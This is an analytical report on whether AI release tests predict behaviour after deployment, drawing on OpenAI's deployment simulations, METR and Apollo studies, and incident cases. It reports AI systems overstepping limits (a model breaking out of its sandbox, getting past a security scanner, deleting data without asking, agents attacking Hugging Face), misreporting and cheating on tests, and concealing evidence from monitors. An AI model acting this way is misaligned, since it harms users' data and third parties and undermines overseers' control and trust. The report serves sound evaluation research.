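Random sampling easily finds common faults but usually misses rare ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Researchers would need to sample about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. If each of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users had one conversation a week, such a failure would happen about 90 times a week.

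OpenAI sets the practical limit much higher, and does not expect the method, as used in these experiments, to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Estimating a rate takes several cases, and noticing a new kind of failure may take more. When the researchers audited real GPT-5.4 traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they had a good chance of finding any kind more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. They found nothing new. If unsafe help with self-harm had not already been tracked, its rate of 3.7 in 100,000 would have put it only just above that threshold.

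Sampling riskier conversations more heavily would help measure rare failures. Suppose that all the one-in-10-million failures come from 1% of conversations, and that researchers can identify that 1% in advance. A sample of a million drawn only from that group should contain about ten failures, and dividing the resulting rate by 100 gives the rate for all traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest work along these lines. However, the method depends on knowing which conversations are riskier, and old conversations won't contain a danger that comes from an ability no earlier model had. Williams and colleagues therefore present simulation as an addition to red-teaming and other tests for rare disasters.

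### Graded replies and harm to people

The study used GPT-5 Thinking to grade replies in both the simulated and the real conversations. As with OpenAI's sycophancy scores, misbehaviour that the grader consistently missed would not show up as a forecasting error. The researchers had validated their graders in earlier work, but several categories also depend on the tested model's written reasoning accurately reflecting its intentions. A later model that revealed less in its reasoning could appear to improve without behaving any better.

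The conversations leave out much of what people do with the models. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that reaches the models through OpenAI's programming interface, and any conversation with an attached file. They also excluded Temporary Chats, which some people may choose for subjects they don't want on record. Rates of misbehaviour in those settings could be higher or lower.

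The study also does not follow anyone after the conversation. A reply that reinforces a delusion counts the same whether the reader laughs at it or stops taking medication. If such replies became half as common but reached people in greater danger, the measured rate would improve even though the harm could grow. The forecasts therefore cover how often the models misbehave, but not how much harm results.

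OpenAI also built the test, chose the categories, graded the outcomes and holds the data. It has been unusually open about unfavourable results, but outsiders cannot repeat the main comparison. In November 2026 Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, announced a six-week pilot in which its staff will work inside OpenAI. They will examine how well the company's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

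OpenAI says simulation has already influenced some of its decisions about releases and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses simulated Codex sessions to forecast misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

At least one other developer, Reflection, has adopted OpenAI's check for evaluation awareness, but not its forecasts of how often a model will misbehave. Reflection's report on the Beam model compares how often Beam mentioned being tested in the company's own safety tests and on WildChat prompts, which stood in for real traffic. The rates were similar except on jailbreak attempts, which Beam sometimes identified as such. Reflection acknowledges that a model can detect a test without mentioning it. Because the company publishes Beam's weights, it could not have checked forecasts of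 misbehaviour against real traffic as OpenAI did.

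## Failures of long-running agents that OpenAI's tests missed

Replaying old conversations helps less when a model can do something new, such as working alone on one problem for days. OpenAI had such a model by the spring of 2026. It disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a long-running model, monitored what it did, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, retrained the model and added monitoring. It then restored limited access.

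In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Instead, it followed the contest's instructions, which require entrants to submit their results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model was working in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have blocked the upload, but after an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and published its entry. Earlier models had given up on the upload.

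The entry did no obvious harm. Other contestants adopted the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. But the model had disobeyed an explicit instruction and broken through a security barrier, and the same behaviour could have been harmful if the results had been confidential.

In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model found a way around the scanner. It openly described what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

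### What a short test leaves out

Short tests give a model less time to go wrong. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing something seriously unauthorised in each hour of work. A 15-minute test will reveal this about once in 400 runs, and 100 such tests have a 22% chance of revealing it. A task lasting 48 hours has a 38% chance of producing the failure. If the risk were the same in every hour, testers could compensate by running more short tests.

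In the speedrun, the risk changed over time. The model needed an hour to find the weakness, so a 30-minute test would have shown it staying inside the sandbox, however many times testers repeated the test. OpenAI's tests of self-harm conversations had the same limitation when they covered only opening messages. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which a short test could miss.

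Grading can also miss a failure. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can have an unacceptable result. Copying a client list into a working folder is normal, and so is sharing that folder with a contractor, but doing both sends the client list outside the company.

Finally, the good record of earlier models came partly from their limitations. They stopped when they met an obstacle, so nobody learned what they would have done if they had kept going. A more persistent model can behave worse in practice even if it is no more willing to break rules.

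### Tests written after the incidents

OpenAI says that when it improved the model's results on the tests based on incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. This amounts to a claim that the tests predict behaviour in use, but the company gives no rates to support it. At the same time, OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, gave users more control, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement. To show that the tests predict behaviour, OpenAI would have to compare several versions of the model under the same safeguards and see whether those with better scores caused fewer incidents.

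To check the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. But the replays covered only failures staff already knew about. In one of the cases rated low severity, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated that case by its outcome, the low rating was partly due to luck.

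OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. This is more reassuring the more sessions staff had run, but OpenAI doesn't say how many they ran.

### A forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI published a warning about this kind of behaviour before most customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026 and released it generally on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published with the limited release, reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, but that the absolute rates remained low. This was a public forecast that could be checked against later events.

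OpenAI had based the forecast on deployment simulation, using the new model to replay its staff's coding sessions. A monitor graded the model's last turn in each session from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 means that the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has seen it only in artificial tests of the monitor. Sol took more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5.

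OpenAI attributes such behaviour mainly to eagerness to finish a task and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. The July version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives examples from internal use. A user asked Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it deleted the contents of machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost. In another case, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

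The July card also reports that level 3 actions increased by a similar amount in real internal use. This is useful evidence that simulation can forecast how coding agents behave, because Williams and colleagues had published no comparison with later outcomes for such agents. The check is not fully independent, because some of the replayed sessions came from staff using an earlier version of Sol, which gave OpenAI experience of the model before it made the forecast.

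Another test in the same card, which measures whether a model can complete a task without overwriting the user's changes, gave a more reassuring result. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, and equal to it on a measure that also required finishing the task. A customer worried about losing data could therefore have read the card and expected either almost no change or more trouble.

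### Lost files after the release

Complaints about lost data appeared within days of the general release. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) described incidents reported by three developers. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026), on the Chinese technology site IT168, named three developers. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, said Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his entire production database, which had never happened to him with another model. Joey Kudish lost files but had backups.

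On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). This happened most often when users had given the model full access to their computer, without a sandbox or automatic review of its actions. Sol would try to define a temporary folder by using the computer's setting for the user's home folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake.

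These reports fit the forecast only loosely. OpenAI had warned that Sol could be careless with destructive actions, and users then lost files. But mixing up two folders is a different fault from deliberately choosing three other machines. The complaints also don't give a rate for Sol or GPT-5.5, and a new flagship model's mistakes get more attention because people watch it closely. The increase that OpenAI measured among its own staff is better evidence that the forecast was right.

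The complaints tell us more about harm, because even a rare failure can cost someone everything on their computer.

Incident databases don't supply the missing rate, because a researcher counting entries would record this episode as one incident whether three people had lost files or 3,000. The OECD's entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), has an AI-written summary that describes significant data loss affecting users around the world.

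OpenAI advises against treating its internal forecast as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Its staff often use the highest reasoning settings, which the company suspects make Sol more persistent and so more likely to overstep. Customers may use lower settings, but they may have fewer protections. A fair comparison would show how often each model deleted files in customers' sessions, with separate figures for sessions with and without a sandbox.

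OpenAI had time to collect such data, because the July version of Sol stayed in use in Codex even after ChatGPT received an updated version on 6 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). But OpenAI has not always checked its forecasts. In the July card, it wrote that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with that model's real behaviour, because it had changed the simulation too much. It said it would prioritise such comparisons in future.

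### A capability test spoiled by cheating

Sol's cheating also prevented METR from reliably estimating the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

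The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

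METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI ability, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion may well be right, but the test designed to support it contributed little.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

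METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing it, and the company had shared the incidents, so METR thought the same methods would probably detect something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, a model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

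A falling misbehaviour rate could therefore mean that the model misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more. One way to tell would be to compare the monitor's findings with damage discovered independently, such as files that users find missing.

### Harm during testing

In July 2026, several OpenAI models did serious harm to another company while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. Most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

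According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. While looking for answers to the test, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour and found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

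The test encouraged this. ExploitGym was one of the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview had done well, but its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checks how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the extra effort could not have raised their scores.

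OpenAI missed several warnings:

- Months earlier, two employees had told executives by email that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report quoted by Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.
- In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI let the evaluation continue, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports.
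- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents using their improvised message board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed some weaknesses, but those in charge did not know how significant the messages were, and testing resumed.

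OpenAI's monitors already read models' reasoning in most of its staff's work with coding agents, but the company did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate in hindsight, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

The intrusion is a poor guide to how often released models would do the same. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Likewise, the models' good behaviour in ChatGPT would have been weak evidence that they would behave well in a test without those protections.

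No release decision could have prevented the harm, because the model was never due for release and the test itself gave it the opportunity to do harm. To prevent such harm, a developer needs safety checks before it starts a risky test or training run. When OpenAI trains or tests a model with tools, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning if the model is at least as capable as Sol. Staff are expected to pause the run or test if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

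The intrusion was the most severe case of its kind that OpenAI had identified. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties about its models' activity during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

In June an OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. It was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). When the government disclosed the breach in September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI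 agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

If the agent was in training or under test, this harm also came before any release decision. If a customer was using it, a release test should help to forecast this kind of breach. A useful incident record would include how the agent was being used when the breach happened.

### Early-warning tests for scheming

Developers' safety policies often rely on precursor tests to warn of a dangerous behaviour before it appears. These tests look for simpler abilities that a model would need first. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines how well the company's own precursor tests worked. Apollo designed them in May 2024 to give early warning of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users want, and based its assessment in the GPT-4o system card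 on them.

Some of the precursor tests required a model to reason about itself, for instance by detecting that a filter was changing its output. The others required it to track what someone else knew, for instance to arrange a party without revealing a baby's sex to the parent. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself. It gave models a goal, let them discover that the goal conflicted with what their developers or users wanted, and recorded whether they responded with deception or sabotage.

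Apollo ran both sets on 22 models, giving each model 100 attempts at each test. Every test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, and the easier ones gave more hints. If the precursors worked, Apollo should have been able to find a reliable warning threshold. For example, it might have found that no model averaging 0.3 on the precursors scored above 0.1 on scheming. A few thresholds missed little, but they were often so loose that they were almost useless.

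Precursor scores also explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. Apollo thinks the hard tests often depended on one unexpected insight that even very capable models missed, so a model could score zero on them and still scheme.

The two sets seem to measure different things. Precursor scores correlated strongly with a general measure of the models' ability (0.816), while scheming scores had a correlation of only 0.412, which was not statistically significant. Squaring these figures suggests that general ability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in precursor scores and about a sixth of the variation in scheming scores. The difference makes sense if scheming tests also measure what a model is inclined to do, as Apollo believes.

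Apollo had a fairly easy version of the forecasting problem. It ran both sets of tests on the same models and could look for the best thresholds afterwards, so in Cronbach and Meehl's terms it was closer to testing concurrent validity than predictive validity. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to choose the threshold in advance and predict the model's behaviour in use rather than its results on another test. This is one small study, and Apollo describes it as less rigorous than a full paper. Apollo recommends testing for the dangerous behaviour directly where possible.

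### Forty-four documented incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the closest thing to a public record of such behaviour outside purpose-built tests. In June 2026 it listed 44 cases in which an agent had knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and for deception. Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case.

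The catalogue gives examples of what agents can do, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do it. Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own capability tests, where it chose the most interesting examples from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Companies supplied two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, and 21 of those are from Anthropic's system cards. That is probably because Anthropic publishes so much detail, and it isn't evidence that its models misbehave more than others.

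The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident or about 700. Without the number of sessions in which agents could have misbehaved, neither figure gives a rate.

METR's reassuring finding about monitoring has a similar weakness, because an agent that successfully hid its actions would probably not appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or not disclosed them.

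## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases fill twelve rows because several contain more than one forecast. Few developers wrote down what they expected to happen after release, so the third column gives what a reader could reasonably have concluded from the test.

| Case | What the developer or researchers tested | What the result implied | What happened | Did the forecast hold? |
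|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | General ability, safety, users' approval | The update would serve users well | It flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew it | Failed |
| GPT-4o and self-harm | Mostly single requests | Safe replies to people at risk | Safeguards weakened in long conversations | Failed for replies; harm is in dispute |
| Health chatbots | Exam questions and complete scenarios | Good advice for the public | Users chose the right action no more often than a control group | Failed |
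| Novices in the laboratory | Expert-level written questions | Substantial help with laboratory work | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without | Impossible to judge |
| GPT-4 Turbo and hacking | Exploit tasks with a plain prompt | Little ability to write exploits | Better tools raised one score from 0.02 to 0.71 | Failed |
| Claude Fable 5 | Attempts to get past its safeguards | Experts would need days | A disputed jailbreak within three days | Impossible to judge |
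| Hacking campaigns with Claude | Unknown, as Anthropic did not name the model | Unknown | Attacks on dozens of organisations | Impossible to judge |
| Grok's image editing | No published test, only written assessments | "Low" risk | Millions of sexualised images | Failed |
| GPT-5.4 | Replies in replayed conversations | Rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour | Large changes usually went the way forecast; one rate was off by a factor of 21 | Mostly held |
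| OpenAI's long-running model | Tests built for shorter tasks | Fit for limited internal use | It broke out of its sandbox | Failed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding sessions | More overreach than GPT-5.5 | A similar rise in internal use | Held for direction |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hacking ability, with safeguards reduced | Nothing yet, as the test was still running | About 700 agents attacked another company | No forecast to judge |

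For health advice, laboratory biology and GPT-4 Turbo, the outcome comes from a more demanding test rather than from ordinary use. The Fable 5 case is unresolved, partly because Anthropic's system card called breaking the safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which one jailbreak of disputed severity can't disprove.

### Why the forecasts failed

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and xAI published no test of whether Grok would sexualise a photograph of a real person. Both failures are therefore classed as untested risks, though the Grok classification would change if xAI turned out to have tested its filters privately. OpenAI's A/B test did put the sycophantic model in front of real users, but it measured whether they liked it, so more data of the same kind would not have exposed the sycophancy.

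In three other failures, the test conditions differed from how people used the models. GPT-4o's self-harm test apparently consisted mostly of single requests, the health tests supplied every relevant symptom, and OpenAI had built its existing agent tests for models that work for shorter periods. Each of these could also be called an untested risk, since nobody had tested long conversations or patients who forget to mention symptoms. A workable rule is to blame the test conditions if the tester already had a score for the thing that went wrong. The distinction matters to readers of a system card, who can see that a test is missing but may be reassured by a score from a test run in the wrong conditions.

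A change in how people used ChatGPT may also have contributed to the self-harm failure. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started to use it for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier, when it was testing GPT-4o. The length of the conversations probably matters more, since OpenAI said that the safeguards could weaken within a single long conversation.

GPT-4 Turbo is the only clear case of under-elicitation. The evidence comes from a public benchmark run on the model when it was already in use, so it shows how testers can underrate an ability, but not that a company released a model because of such a mistake.

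None of the failures can be clearly attributed to people adapting after release. The attackers who posed as security testers to get past Claude's training did adapt, but outsiders don't know which forecast, if any, they proved wrong. In two of the cases people had little time to adapt, since the flattering version of GPT-4o lasted a few days and Fable 5's original safeguards were in public use for about three days. The lack of a clear example here is therefore poor evidence that adaptation is rare.

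In the Hugging Face attack, the harm came before OpenAI had made any release decision, and the same has happened at another tester, AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking evaluation on 28 July 2026. The agents being tested had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters, which measures ability better but makes the test more dangerous.

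The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another possible cause, sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it does elsewhere. Researchers have observed it in experiments. None of the cases compared here clearly shows it, but it would be hard to detect if a model did it well.

The other is a habit of testing only against attackers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared its 336 main records of agent failures with InjecAgent, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for an agent to follow. Such tests leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as Sol's deletion of its users' files. Employees of a company that sells security products for agents wrote the registry, so they have an interest in which failures get attention.

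### Where forecasts did better

Both forecasts that held up came from OpenAI's replays of real sessions, so testing under conditions close to real use seems to help. The A/B test of GPT-4o shows that such conditions are not enough if the test doesn't measure the right thing.

Common faults were somewhat easier to forecast than rare ones. In the figures that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, five faults appeared more than 100 times per 100,000 replies, and the median forecast for these was off by a factor of 1.2. The median forecast for the other 15 was off by a factor of about 1.55, and the two largest errors were among them. With only five common faults, the difference could be due to chance, but there is a good statistical reason to expect it.

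*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* audits eight test suites and finds them large enough for frequent harms but about a thousand times too small for rare ones. Suppose testers run 520 prompts to find out whether a developer has halved a harm rate. If the old rate was above about 1 in 750, finding no failures is stronger evidence than finding one would be. Below that rate, it is weaker evidence, and it soon provides almost none as the rate falls.

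Forecasts of direction did better than forecasts of exact rates, but only for large changes. OpenAI's simulation correctly predicted the direction of nearly all the large changes in disallowed content. In the 14 comparisons where the real rate moved by a factor of less than 1.5, it was right eight times, and the older Challenging Prompts were right nine times. Neither result is much better than chance, and the tests of GPT-5.1 did no better. This is tolerable for developers, who most need to know about large changes, but it makes a small improvement in a system card weak evidence of any improvement in use.

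### Whether the kind of test matters

Both successes came from behaviour tests, but the failures with GPT-4o and the long-running model did too, so the design of a test probably matters more than its kind. Whatever their quality, behaviour tests are also easier to check against what happens after release, because a developer can count deceptive replies in its own logs, while an attack carried out with a jailbroken model may never be discovered.

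Capability tests erred in both directions. Testing GPT-4 Turbo with a plain prompt and no tools underestimated what it could do. Medical exams overestimated how useful chatbots were because the exams didn't involve patients. Underestimating a model is the more serious error for a developer worried about misuse, while overestimating it is more serious for a hospital choosing a chatbot.

Safeguard tests have the thinnest record, with one disputed case and one product for which the company published no test. Part of the difficulty is what testers choose to report. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that a test is informative only if it gives different results for safe and unsafe models. If testers can jailbreak 90% of poorly protected models but only 10% of well-protected ones, their failure to jailbreak a model raises the odds that it is well protected ninefold. In a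 search for a harm that occurs once in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts to raise the odds as much. If the same testers could jailbreak 90% of both kinds, their failure would not be evidence either way.

AISI had found a way past every system it tested by December 2025, Computer Weekly reported, so a successful attack by AISI does not on its own show that one system's safeguards are worse than another's. Safeguards did better in a test described in Anthropic's card for Fable 5, where the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a hacking benchmark. That benchmark measures exploitation, not ways of hiding it, so the result is stronger evidence that the classifiers catch open attempts than that they catch disguised ones.

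### Why there is no success rate

Two of the eight forecasts with a verdict (25%) proved correct, but that figure is meaningless as an estimate of how often release tests forecast correctly.

OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The public knows how the company tested the April 2025 update because it had to withdraw that update and explain why. Updates that passed their tests and then caused no trouble get no post-mortem, so they are missing from the table. The successes are public because OpenAI chose to publish its forecasts, and a company with worse results could have kept quiet. The first bias makes testing look less predictive than it is, the second makes it look more predictive, and nobody knows which is larger.

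Collecting more incidents would not remove the problem. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, and treats it as a sample of what became visible rather than a complete count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations define and report incidents so inconsistently that they are hard to compare. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, much of the apparent pattern in how serious the failures were and how independently the agents acted correlates with the kind of disclosure each record came from.

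*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audits 22 incidents, only one of which happened in deployment. Twelve happened in evaluations and six in internal tests, and the other three began in training or testing set-ups that turned out to have a route to public services. Agents may well behave worse in tests, which often remove their safeguards. But testers also watch agents closely and write up what they see, and few customers do either. According to the paper, reports written after an incident record the attempt that succeeded, so failed attempts go uncounted.

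Compulsory reporting would only partly help. American companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system that drives more miles has more chances to crash, and that several reports may describe the same crash. Without mileage figures, the number of reports doesn't show which system is safer.

### Whether the tests worked by finding faults in time

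A defender of release testing could say that this record leaves out testing's successes. When testers find a fault and engineers fix it, the harm never happens, so there is no case to record. On this view, the recorded failures are the few faults that testing missed, out of many that it caught.

Fable 5 is the best case for testing before release. Without safeguards, the underlying model produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on a Firefox test, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it added protections because of results like these, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them, according to *Redeploying Fable 5*. Anthropic's tests also showed that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Changes to the standing instructions in the Claude app largely fixed that, but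 other companies' products built on the model may not have the same instructions.

The long-running model fits the pattern less well, because OpenAI found its faults through monitored use by staff rather than through its existing tests. If limited internal use counts as a test, testing did find the faults, but only after the model had broken out of its sandbox, and a similar failure could do more harm next time.

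Sol's case shows that a test can predict harm without preventing it, a distinction the argument misses. The replayed sessions gave a correct warning, but OpenAI released the model anyway, and some customers lost their files. The argument doesn't apply to the GPT-4o update or Grok, because no known test identified the fault in time for anyone to fix it.

The defender is probably right that these cases make release testing look worse than it is. It is hard to tell how much worse, because when no harm follows a release, engineers may have fixed a dangerous fault, or the fault might never have hurt anyone. The argument also depends on testers getting access early enough for faults to be fixed before release. Findings from AISI's earlier evaluations led to changes in Anthropic's defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, but Anthropic did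 not give the institute the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 before launch. AISI can still find faults in that model, but people are already using it.

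## How to compare past test results with what happened after release

To find out how often release tests forecast correctly, a researcher has to start from a complete list of releases, including those after which nothing went wrong. Downing, Shah and colleagues did this for medicines in 2017. According to their abstract, which appears in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, they took all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017. They counted three kinds of safety event: withdrawals over safety concerns, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and FDA safety communications. They found 123 events, three of them withdrawals, across 71 of the drugs (32%).

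Downing and colleagues then looked for features known at approval that were associated with later events. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.90 times the rate of events of other drugs, and those with accelerated approval had 2.20 times the rate. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events (0.46 times the rate), perhaps because the FDA settles easy cases quickly. A similar analysis of AI releases could examine the allegation in several lawsuits that OpenAI rushed its testing. Based on the drug results, it should record both how long testing took and how close to a fixed launch date it ended.

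### One model, one deployment, one risk

Each row of an AI study should cover one model, one deployment and one risk. A single verdict on "Grok" would mix a private app with an account that posts images in public, and a single verdict on GPT-4o would mix flattery with self-harm. One row might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Deployment | Codex, for customers who gave it full access to their computers |
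| Risk | Deleting files without permission |
| Forecast in the system card | More common than with GPT-5.5, but still rare |
| Outcome | Share of sessions in which it happened |
| Window | 90 days from general release on 9 July 2026 |
| Comparison | GPT-5.5 in sessions of the same kind |

The researcher needs to choose releases by a rule that doesn't depend on what happened later. A Californian law, SB 53, helps with recent releases because it requires developers to publish a report with every new frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

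The law also covers "substantially modified" versions of existing models, but each large developer decides what counts as one and explains how in its safety framework. A developer might not count an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter people. A new button in the product, like the one X added to pictures in December 2025, doesn't change the model. The researcher should therefore add updates and product changes from the companies' public release notes.

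One row for each of five risks in 40 releases would give 200 rows. Rows from the same release are not independent, because a careless developer may get several risks wrong at once. If results within a release have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 rows carry about as much information as 200/(1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 91 independent ones.

### Coding forecasts without knowing the outcome

A coder who knows that Sol deleted people's files will easily find a warning in its system card. Two coders should read each card separately, without its date or the model's name, and write down what it implies about harm after release before they see the outcomes. This won't work perfectly for famous cases, since anyone who follows AI would recognise GPT-4o. The researcher can ask the coders afterwards to guess each model, and check whether the results change without the ones they guessed correctly. A language model could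 also do the coding if its training data ended before the release and it had no internet access.

For each risk, the coders record whether the card implies that the new model will cause more or less trouble than the previous one, where the new model should rank among earlier ones, and how likely the chosen outcome is. They need a fixed table for turning phrases into probabilities. Anthropic wrote that breaking Fable 5's safeguards would be "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which one coder might read as a 2% chance and another as 20%.

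The researcher should publish how well the coders agreed, corrected for chance. Suppose two coders each rate 70% of the rows "low risk" and agree on 80% of all rows. By chance, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A low kappa would be a useful finding, because it would mean the cards are too vague to contain forecasts.

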